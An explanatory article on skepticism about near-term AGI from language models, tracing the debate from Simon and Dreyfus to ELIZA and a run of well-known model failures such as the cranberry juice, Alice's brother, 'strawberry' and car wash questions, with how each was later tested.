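# Skepticism about imminent AGI from language models, and its part in the hype debate

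## What does it mean to say that AGI is near, and who doubts it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. Since about 2020, most of the debate over how soon AGI will arrive has focused on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Proponents hold that AGI from language models is a few years off or has already arrived, and some of them dread it. Skeptics doubt this for quite different reasons, and people on both sides regularly answer one kind of doubt with an argument that addresses another.

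### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often part of a word. Software cuts the user's question into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, so the model receives "kettle" as one or two numbers rather than six letters. The model then uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every token on the list. After "she put the kettle on the", it might give "stove" 60 percent, "hob" 20 percent and "moon" almost zero. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred rounds. Because of the randomness, the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next, so a single screenshot doesn't show how reliably a model answers a question.

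The probabilities come from training. Engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run it over trillions of tokens of text. At each position, they compare its prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. It is close to zero when *p* is nearly 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty. Scaling means training with more text, more computing power and more parameters.

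After this stage, a model can continue text but answers questions unreliably. Companies therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on its own attempts. People or automatic checks score these attempts, and the training makes high-scoring ones more probable. Reasoning models extend this training by learning to write out intermediate steps before the answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next, so it can use earlier results in later steps. Writing more tokens also lets it do more computation on the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of researchers published in February 2026, credits such systems with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that review, developers increasingly seek improvements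 after the initial training, but the resulting models still fail at tasks as simple as counting objects.

Critics often describe language models as predicting words from other words, a phrase that the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender use in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). The phrase describes the loop that produces the output well enough, but it no longer fully describes the training. When engineers reward a model for code that runs or a sum that comes out right, it learns more than which token usually comes next.

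### Who expects AGI soon

R&D World, a trade magazine, uses AGI in the ordinary sense of AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually any intellectual task. Other definitions set different thresholds, so anyone who says that AGI is near is assuming a particular threshold, whether or not they realize it.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. He expected it within a couple of years, though still "jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks, including programming, but bad at some very basic things. His forecast covers intellectual work done on a computer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the field had already achieved AGI, but he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, who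 runs the investment company SoftBank, promised AGI "very, very soon" at Donald Trump's press conference on Stargate, a project to build AI infrastructure.

Some people who take the prospect just as seriously are appalled by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about machine superintelligence for two decades, fears that developers will build it before anyone can control it. Hanna and Bender pair him with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects limitless abundance from the same technology, and they have no sympathy for either man. The pairing is fair as far as capability goes. Although Yudkowsky wants the laboratories to stop, his view of what their machines could become is closer to Brockman's than to that of most of Brockman's critics.

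### Four kinds of doubt

Technical skeptics argue that language models will not lead to AGI, however large they become. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued this for longer than almost anyone. In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he said that scaling is an empirical regularity like Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, and that such regularities run out. He found Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 underwhelming and cited them as signs that scaling was fading. Two releases from a single year are not enough to show that the trend has ended, and later models could show that it continues.

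His other argument applies to any release. He says systems of this type often fail on tasks unlike those they were trained on, a point he traces to his own work in 1998. He also thinks the mind has parts that work in different ways, while a language model applies one mechanism to everything. He would prefer hybrid designs, or specialized systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules.

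People can doubt language models on technical grounds and still be quite optimistic about AI. In *The AI Illusion* (2026), the speech-technology researcher Roberto Pieraccini notes that some leading proponents of world models, systems that learn to predict how an environment changes, regard language models as a dead end. The best known is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who left to found a company based on world models. Pieraccini calls language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing, but expects other kinds of model to replace them eventually.

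Definitional doubt is about whether "AGI" has a clear enough meaning. Hanna and Bender write that AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning". They point out that OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a different test, whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. If the term really is that loose, "AGI is near" and "AGI is decades away" are both neither true nor false, so a skeptic who relies on this argument can't consistently offer a later date. Anyone who wants to argue about dates has to fix a definition first, and Huang's viral app shows how much a generous definition can change the conclusion.

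Most of *The Myth of AGI* is a political argument that the claim serves the people who make it. Hanna and Bender say that talk of AGI helps executives collect private capital and public money while avoiding accountability. They say it also helped motivate the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 (the Senate later dropped it). They advise readers to ask which social problems a speaker is covering up. The question is sensible to ask of Son, who was announcing an investment at the time, but it does not settle whether he was wrong, since people can profit from forecasts that come true.

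People can distrust AI without being skeptical about AGI, though commentators often count public distrust as a form of that skepticism. A translator who expects software to take her work has good reason to distrust the companies that sell it, but that gives her no particular reason to doubt what the software can do. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that artificial intelligence might be possible but that people should still never hand important decisions to it. Polls on trust in AI are therefore a poor measure of how many people expect AGI.

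### The quarrel before language models

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Even better known is his prediction that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this forecast to 1965, when Simon published *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Luke Muehlhauser, who traced many such quotations to their sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 (Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*).

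Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate the forecast. In the same passage, for instance, Simon expected human workers to keep a comparative advantage in some manual jobs and in face-to-face services. But this qualifies his economic claim more than his technological one. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so a person can have one even over a machine that does everything better. Simon's claim about what machines would be capable of can still be taken more or less literally, and it had not come true by 1980.

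He did not speak for the whole field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. Not all of the famous quotations are reliable, either. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky of MIT had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

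The sharpest early reply came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had recruited to evaluate the AI work of Simon and his colleague Allen Newell (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined the ten-year predictions of 1957 and checked the reported successes one at a time. In 1960, a chess program written by Simon's group had lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A reviewer had praised another program for a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around 300 AD. He repeatedly found quick early success followed by unexpected trouble. He compared the optimists to alchemists, whose success in distilling quicksilver kept them trying to make gold, and to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon.

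Dreyfus attributed the trouble to context. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and their meaning depends on it in turn, so a program that must fix every meaning exactly before it can use any of them faces a circular task. People avoid this by leaving meanings vague and making them only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on ordinary language would have to wait for computers of "an entirely different sort".

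Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter titled "Liars?". Muehlhauser suspected that Dreyfus's critics were right until he read the 1965 paper, which he judged largely correct about the AI of its day, and for roughly the right reasons.

It is less clear how far Dreyfus's argument applies to language models. He was right to doubt Simon's date for a computer chess champion, since no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. But the winner was a digital computer that relied on an enormous amount of search, an approach from which he had expected little. Language models also run on digital computers, and they cope well with words whose meaning depends on context. Muehlhauser observes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed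 with the techniques of the 1960s. Language models refute Dreyfus if he is taken literally, but on Muehlhauser's reading, a program that learns graded associations from examples instead of following explicit rules is a fair candidate for the different sort of machine he was asking for.

Speech recognition later went through a similar cycle. Pieraccini recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues believed natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. It arrived nearly thirty years later, through a completely different technology.

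### ELIZA

In January 1966, a month after the date on Dreyfus's paper, Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* described a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template for that keyword, and reassembled the pieces in a stock form. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could match a template that looks for "you" followed later by "me", take the word between them, and return "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled any other verb there the same way. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. He wrote that the knowledge and insight users credited to the program were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he intended the program as a platform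 for research on communication between people and machines, and that its fame as a chatbot rests on a misunderstanding.

People still responded strongly to ELIZA. Smithsonian magazine quotes Weizenbaum as saying that some subjects were very hard to convince that it was not human. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This is the ELIZA effect, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later defined as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols".

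The original evidence for the ELIZA effect is weaker than its fame suggests. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reports hand-edited records which indicate that the best-known ELIZA conversation was tidied before it was printed. It also notes that later writers have often confused the secretary with the unnamed young woman in that conversation. The secretary's request for privacy does not show that she thought the program understood her, since people also want privacy for a diary.

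Marcus applies the idea to present systems, which he calls "deeply flawed imitators" that prey on the ELIZA effect. His warning seems right about conversation, because a fluent and sympathetic reply is poor evidence of understanding, whatever produced it. It applies much less to results that do not depend on anyone's impression, such as code that passes its tests or a proof that a separate program has checked.

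## Which basic questions have language models failed, and what became of each failure?

A language model that writes fluently can still fail questions any adult can answer. In January 2020 Marcus tried such questions on GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could only continue whatever text a user typed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced the results two years later in *My Bet*. When the text described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies.

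GPT-3 followed within months. A forum user retried Marcus's questions on it and reported in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* that it handled all of them well. The user had framed the questions as part of a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers correctly. This framing helps a program that continues text because the likely next words in such a conversation are right answers, whereas a sentence about cookies on its own could come from a joke or a riddle. Critics and defenders have argued ever since over which wordings are fair.

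### Cranberry juice

In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3 for failures. OpenAI did not give them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. The best-known prompt describes someone who pours a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. The mixture looks fine, and the person is very thirsty and can't smell it because of a cold. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and is told, "You are now dead."

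In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published all 157 tests and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded every prompt that the game handled sensibly, without recording how many. Some of the remaining tests were near-duplicates. The failures are real, but nobody can estimate a failure rate from them. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, the magazine article that presented the tests, Marcus and Davis blamed OpenAI's secrecy for the small sample and suspected that they had missed more serious problems.

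Marcus and Davis ran other versions of the test that help to explain the error. With the model's randomness switched off, they replaced the grape juice with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, and each time GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital. They marked all three as successes. But every version, including the original, reads like a story about accidental poisoning, in which a thirsty person who can't smell anything drinks an ingredient they haven't noticed, and GPT-3 gave it the usual ending. Its success with bleach is therefore weak evidence that it had any knowledge of bleach.

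By early 2022 OpenAI had updated GPT-3, and some of its old failures no longer appeared. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, described one of them. Asked to explain an odd correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, GPT-3 had earlier rambled about corn, krill and North Korean phone users. After the update, it replied every time that there was no known reason. The title refers to the worry that OpenAI had fixed individual answers that critics had made famous.

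Alexander's rerun in June 2022 partly dealt with this worry. He gave the newer GPT-3 Marcus's exact wording and checked each case with a similar example of his own, in case someone had added the famous one by hand. He found no sign of that. He judged that the newer model got between five and seven right of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six the original GPT-3 had failed. For the prompt about mixing cranberry and grape juice, the newer model wrote that the drinker took a sip to find out whether the mixture tasted bad.

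Readers may disagree about whether some of the remaining answers are errors. The model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus had marked the same answer from GPT-2 as wrong, since people in New Jersey mostly speak English. Alexander replied that an American who bothers to mention being fluent in a language probably doesn't mean English. When he asked the model for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, it answered English.

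Davis and Marcus (2022) objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that Alexander had tested only old failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. They were right, and his method could also show improvement where there was none, because answers vary from run to run and the same model will answer some failed questions correctly on a second try.

They ran 80 of their own prompts, including the ones that GPT-3 had got right in 2020. The success rate rose from 45 to 50 percent and the failure rate fell from 45 to 40 percent, changes small enough for chance to explain. GPT-3 did worse on a question about six frogs on a log, where two leave and three join. It answered seven, correctly, in 2020 and five in 2022. Its answers about drinks also changed. The newer model's output described spitting out the bleach and said the grape juice would probably be fine, but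 it now treated suntan lotion as harmless.

These results are more compatible than the argument about them suggests. Davis and Marcus graded strictly, failing one reply about soup only because it also suggested asking the waiter for a fork. They agreed that GPT-3 had become much less prone to bizarre answers. So the newsworthy errors were disappearing, while smaller errors remained common on prompts chosen for difficulty.

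After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it answered all 15 questions in Alexander's article correctly. Several readers were unimpressed, because the questions had been online for years and were probably in the training data. Another reader pointed out that the web pages mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned the right ones from them. The poster reworded a couple of the examples, and GPT-4 still passed. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 had not just memorized the answers to these 15 questions, but the other prompts from 2020 were not tested in the same way.

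### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

The next well-known set of questions was nonsensical, unlike those of Marcus and Davis. It appeared in Hofstadter's June 2022 essay in The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 when someone had transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a violin breaks into four parts if a jelly bean falls on it. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea.

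His question about the world record for walking across the English Channel was less absurd than he thought. A forum commenter pointed out that an asylum seeker had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours.

GPT-3 invented answers to nonsense questions partly because it was continuing a document. In ordinary text, questions are seldom nonsense and answers usually follow them, so a confident answer is the likely continuation. Each invented answer also made another more likely, because it became part of the text GPT-3 was continuing. The forum discussion *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* tested this by telling GPT-3 that some questions would be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". GPT-3 then rejected many of the nonsense questions.

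The changed prompt refutes less of Hofstadter's case than its supporters believed. One participant suggested that GPT-3 might start from a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense, and that the warning might raise this to 1 in 3. To become 80 percent sure, a reader who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one, while a reader who starts at 1 in 3 needs evidence only 8 times as likely. A superficial clue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in one sentence, could be enough for the 1 in 3 reader, even one with no grasp of what either term means. The argument is sound, although the numbers are guesses.

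The new prompt didn't work very well either. One participant found that GPT-3 called a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents nonsense, apparently because it couldn't answer it. Davis got equally mixed results when the model could also reply that it didn't know. It correctly identified a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster as a trick, but replied that it didn't know whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driver's license or whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

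ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and a commenter in the same discussion, linking to a social media post, reported that it handled Hofstadter's questions with no special instructions. If so, the questions stumped language models for about six months. Hofstadter later changed his mind about the technology, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* records. Language models kept inventing answers for much longer. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, described in February 2026 a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back and the models gave confident verdicts.

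### Alice's brother

A reader of the GPT-4 post summed up Marcus's position as saying that models would come to solve individual examples, but that physical, social and practical reasoning would stay hard for them. Another reader replied that, if so, someone should be able to build a test that models keep failing. The closest to such a test in these years was a question about a girl called Alice.

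*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) told each model how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The correct answer includes Alice herself, so if she has four sisters and one brother, her brother has five sisters. Models often answered four, sometimes after writing that they had double-checked.

The researchers used four pairs of numbers and three kinds of instruction, with at least 30 trials for each combination. One instruction asked only for a solution, one urged the model to think carefully, and one told it to write only the answer. GPT-4o was right 65 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 43 percent. Most models stayed well below 20 percent, and some never answered correctly. These averages include the answer-only trials, which the researchers meant as a low baseline, so they understate what the models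 could do when free to reason.

The swings in accuracy between pairs of numbers are harder to excuse, because the reasoning required is the same for each pair. In 60 trials on each pair, GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Taking a majority vote over many runs would not have helped, because where a model did badly, its most frequent answer was wrong.

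To find the cause, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence but asked instead how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Most models scored close to 100 percent on all three questions, including models that had scored zero on the original. So these models could read the sentence, add small numbers and work out that Alice is a girl.

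*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) proposes that the models fail to switch viewpoint. The problem introduces Alice as the person who has sisters, but answering it requires counting her as one of her brother's sisters. This explanation fits the results on the control questions, none of which needs that switch, but it doesn't explain why scores swing between pairs of numbers. As Nezhurina and colleagues point out, a model that couldn't switch viewpoint would fail on every pair, and GPT-4 succeeded on some. They concluded that the models could do each step but did not reliably recognize the same problem when the numbers changed. Consistent with this, adding "Alice is female" raised the average score, although "she" had already made that clear.

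A follow-up paper, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), added reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. These did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their scores still swung depending on which pair of numbers the problem used. Some of the apparent progress may also come from memorization. The researchers compared how models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on versions of the problem that were older and newer than the model, and took the difference as evidence that the older ones had leaked into its training data. When they trained a small Llama model on examples of the problem, it went from zero to strong performance, which showed that such leakage would be enough to raise scores.

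Although the peer-reviewed paper appeared in January 2026, those reasoning models date from late 2024 and early 2025. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey from the following month, still lists the question about Alice, but its example of a wrong answer comes from the original 2024 work. No systematic test of the question on the leading models of late 2026 appears to have been published, so it shouldn't be cited as one they get wrong. Their ability to do much harder mathematics doesn't show that they have solved it either, since GPT-4 could do harder mathematics too.

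### 9.11 and 9.9

In July 2024, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside and others circulated the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. GPT-4o and several of its rivals often chose 9.11. As a decimal, 9.9 equals 9.90, so it is larger.

The models probably made this mistake because text orders such expressions in several ways. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, section 9.11 of a manual comes after section 9.9, and September 11 comes after September 9. Tokens may add to the confusion. If the software splits the numbers at the decimal point, the model receives 11 and 9 as separate tokens, and 11 is larger. As in Alexander's defence of "Spanish" for Trenton, the model's answer would be right in another setting. That defence is weaker here, because most people who see the two expressions without context read them as numbers, and the models often explained their choice as though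 they were comparing decimals.

By the end of 2024, reasoning models usually answered correctly when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. Such a model can write 9.9 as 9.90 and compare the digits in order. This judgement rests on people's informal attempts, with little careful measurement. A proper retest would use many pairs of numbers, because the original pair is now so famous that a model may have learned the answer.

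### The letters in "strawberry"

In the summer of 2024, users found that GPT-4o and other leading models often counted two r's in "strawberry", which has three. This happened mostly because the models process text as tokens, which often contain several letters, rather than letter by letter.

A tokenizer is software that cuts text into tokens. The one OpenAI used for GPT-4 cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" when the word is at the start of a text, but after a space the whole word is usually a single token. The model receives only the tokens' numbers, and nothing in the number for "berry" shows that the word contains an r.

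So the model has to learn the spelling separately. Its training text includes dictionaries, spelling lessons and people correcting each other, which can teach it that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two. Then it has to add these up. If it answers at once, it must do all this in the single round of computation that produces the token "two" or "three". "Two" may also have an advantage, though this is a guess, because people who are unsure how to spell the word tend to ask whether it has one r or two before the y, and the answer to that question is two.

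Counting the r's in "strawberry" is easier if the model first writes out the letters, separated by spaces or commas. Each letter then has its own token in the text the model uses for its next step, so the model can number each r in order. It still needs to know the spelling, but it no longer has to recall it and count at the same time. A model that can run programs can more easily use one line of code to count the letters exactly.

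In 2023, some readers of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* had already blamed tokens for GPT-4's failures when Marcus asked it about the third word or letter of a sentence. One of them noticed that tokens didn't really explain the failures with whole words, which have spaces between them, and suggested that such requests were too rare in training. Another accepted the excuse but was reluctant to use the word "superintelligent" for "something that cannot reliably count to three".

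OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The project had been called Strawberry internally, and the company showed the model correctly counting the r's in "strawberry". By then so many people had written about this question that the answer was bound to enter later training data, which made the question nearly useless as a test.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and within a day or so the sociologist Kieran Healy posted a conversation in which it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two, and defended the number when he questioned it. At launch, ChatGPT chose automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and a short spelling question would probably go to the fast one. Users who switched on the reasoning model generally got the right count. The example spread quickly and influenced how GPT-5 was received, though it was a single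 conversation.

### How long the failures lasted

Models kept failing simple questions after "blueberry". A number of them later gave the wrong answer when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and the safety review that heise online covered in February 2026 still listed counting objects as a weakness. That same month, in his introduction to the essay with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, Marcus wrote of a "continuing stream of ridiculous AI fails". Screenshots of failures are easy to collect when hundreds of millions of people use these systems, but they don't show how often the models fail. Nobody appears to have published a simple failure yet for the models released since the summer of 2026 with its exact wording, settings and results over repeated trials, as Nezhurina and colleagues did for the Alice question.

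Judging by GPT-4's answers, language models no longer fail the questions about the trophies, the cookies and the cranberry juice. After models passed the letter-counting question for one word, they failed it for another. Informal reports say that models now pass Hofstadter's questions and the one about the two decimals. In published tests, models have improved on the question about Alice's brother but do not consistently answer it correctly.

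| Question | First reported | Models that failed | Leading models passed by | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trophies and cookies | January 2020 | GPT-2 | June 2022, updated GPT-3 | GPT-4 also passed in 2023 |
| Cranberry and grape juice | August 2020 | GPT-3 | June 2022 on Alexander's grading; Davis and Marcus called their own result flawed | GPT-4 passed in 2023 |
| Nonsense questions | June 2022 | GPT-3 | About December 2022, ChatGPT, on a second-hand report | No systematic retest known |
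| Sisters of Alice's brother | June 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and many others | No steady pass published | Reasoning models up to early 2025 did better but unevenly; no retest known on models of late 2026 |
| 9.11 or 9.9 | July 2024 | GPT-4o and several rivals | About the end of 2024, reasoning models, informally | No systematic retest known |
| R's in "strawberry" | Summer 2024 | GPT-4o and others | September 2024, o1-preview | Returned as "blueberry" |
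| B's in "blueberry" | August 2025 | GPT-5 on its default setting | August 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning on, informally | No systematic retest known |

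## Why did language models tell people to walk to the car wash?

Researchers have examined one viral failure from early 2026 in some detail, though most such failures get little careful testing before people lose interest. On February 15, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, posted screenshots of Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral answering a question that began "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ended "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because a car wash can't clean a car that is still at home.

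The post got 1,499 points and 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and became a meme within a week. Under one joke about it, Meron35 (2026) posted the intermediate steps of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese reasoning model, including the remark that if the user walks, "the car stays home". The question also spread to car news. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* tried a distance of 40 meters, and ChatGPT answered "definitely walk".

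### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

The first large test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, appeared four days after the post. Wunderlich put Kévin's wording to each model through Opper, which sells access to many models through one service. On a single run, 42 models chose walking and 11 chose driving. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times, and only five chose driving every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose driving seven times out of ten, but 33 models never did, including the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

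The wrong answers usually explained that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some of the right answers had equally poor reasoning. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. On the next ten runs, it gave much the same reasoning but recommended walking.

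Opper benefits commercially when models are unreliable, because its product supplies them with better context, which Wunderlich's article recommends. That is a reason to be wary of his remarks about what the failure means for companies, but he published the data from every run, so the counts are easy to check.

The format of the test is a bigger problem. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a field for its reasoning. This makes the answers easy to count, but it prevents a model from asking where the car is or giving a conditional answer. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense only if the car is already there. The format recorded this answer only as "walk". The order of the fields could matter too, because a model that has to choose before doing any reasoning can't use the explanation it writes afterwards.

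Wunderlich also kept each provider's default settings, which don't always include extended reasoning. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's scores partly support him. Grok 4.1 chose driving eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only two times out of ten, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which is older and cheaper than most of the others, was right all ten times.

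Many people objected that humans would fail the question too. To test this, Wunderlich had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, ask about 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5 percent chose driving. He writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but by his own scores it beats 46, since the other seven chose driving at least eight times out of ten.

GPT-5's score of seven out of ten is numerically close to the human result of 71.5 percent, but the two measure different things. Each person answered once, so the human result is the share of people who chose driving. GPT-5's score is how often one system chose driving when asked repeatedly. Someone who has realized that the car needs to be at the car wash will presumably say so again if asked again, whereas GPT-5 could give the right explanation on one run and write about fuel efficiency on the next.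 It is also unclear why 28.5 percent of people chose walking. Some may have imagined a different situation, and others may have tapped a button without much thought.

### Instructions that change the answer

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested what gets a model to say "drive". Jo, an independent researcher, had noticed that InterviewMate, a program that coaches people through job interviews, answered "drive" when ordinary chatbots said "walk". InterviewMate runs on a language model and places a long set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. Jo tested parts of such a prompt separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance changed to 100 meters.

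One part told the model to act as an expert adviser. Another gave it a profile of the user. A third was STAR, a template job applicants use to structure their answers, which made the model describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The table also includes results from Jo's later experiment on the next version of the model.

| Model | Instructions before the question | Answers that said "drive" |
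|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser role | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser role and user profile | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser role and template | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser role, template and profile | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All of these and extra background information | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Adviser role and template | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
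| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Template inside InterviewMate's full prompt, first profile | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Template inside InterviewMate's full prompt, second profile | 6 of 20 |

Jo attributes the template's success to the line about the task. That line was about moving the car in all 17 correct answers, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and about moving the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car has to get there, "drive" is a likely continuation. The pattern fits this explanation, but a model that was already going to answer correctly would also tend to write about the car.

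Ambiguity in the question may explain part of the failure, but it can't excuse much of it. Kévin didn't say where the car was, so a literal-minded reader could suppose that it was already at the car wash. Some users of other models found that adding a sentence about the car's location was enough to fix the answer. According to Jo's profile, however, the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, and Sonnet 4.5 still told her to walk in 14 of 20 trials. Also, if the car were already at the car wash, the user would have nothing to drive there, and there would be little reason to offer driving as an option.

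Sonnet 4.5 also had the relevant fact available. After each wrong answer, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no system prompt, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 trials. The question nearly states the answer, but it could only help a model that can connect washing a car with having the car there. Jo also reports that answers written with the template were harder to correct, but that finding rests on three wrong answers in one condition and one in another, which are too few to support it.

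By March, InterviewMate itself was telling people to walk. Its prompt contained the template along with more than 60 lines of other instructions. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo compared this prompt with the ten-line version on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The short version produced the right answer every time, while the long one did so in none of 20 trials with one applicant's profile and in six of 20 with another's.

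Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. This happened in one informal test, where the answer opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. But in the 20 trials that failed completely, the model never mentioned that the car had to be there. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and cast the model as a candidate in a job interview, and either could have crowded out the reasoning.

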